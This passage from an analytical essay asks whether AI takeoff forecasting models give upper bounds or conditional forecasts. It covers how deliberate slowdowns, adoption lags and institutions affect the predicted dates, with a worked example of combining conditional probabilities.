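Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for general ability than for programming. It would weaken if AI began to improve as quickly as it has at code in work where companies have little data. The factory record is also less useful for software sold to a willing buyer than for work in which several parties must agree to change.

### Upper bound, conditional forecast or biased prediction?

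None of the three models gives an upper bound on the speed of takeoff. Each omits something that would make progress faster, and some progress has already outpaced two of them. Effective compute grew much faster than Davidson assumed, and Lifland and colleagues had given very low odds to the acceleration that METR reported. It would be a serious mistake for planners to treat the models' median dates as the earliest possible ones.

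If a takeoff model correctly predicts when AI will gain a capability, wide use can't come before that date, so anyone using the model to forecast employment or tax revenue should add time for adoption.

The AI Futures Model does fairly well as a conditional forecast because its authors stated their condition in August. The model now simulates training runs, so users can see how the dates would change if a policy limited computing power. Davidson's model and GATE also let users change the inputs. Institutions are harder to treat as conditions because none of the models has an input for a court case or a hostile workforce.

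The assumption that nobody will deliberately slow AI development is unusual because the forecasters themselves are trying to bring about a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Anthropic expects its own figures to change if they do. ERDA's fusion forecasts, by contrast, depended on funding that nobody at the agency wanted Congress to cut.

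If governments stopped large training runs in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appeared that year, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. But not every delay that results from a choice would count as deliberate. A power shortage wouldn't count, nor would a company's decision that a model wasn't worth its cost, and a long safety review would be a borderline case. The forecasters should say in advance which delays they will accept as excuses.

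Readers who want to use a conditional forecast to predict what will happen also need the chance that its condition holds. Suppose someone gives a 55% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent that. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. People who quote the 55% as the overall chance introduce a bias, even if the modelers did nothing wrong.

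The same thing happens when people use the forecast date for a capability as the date for economic change. The bias in that case has a known direction, but forecasts of when a capability will work in the laboratory have been both too early and too late, so no fixed multiplier would have corrected them.
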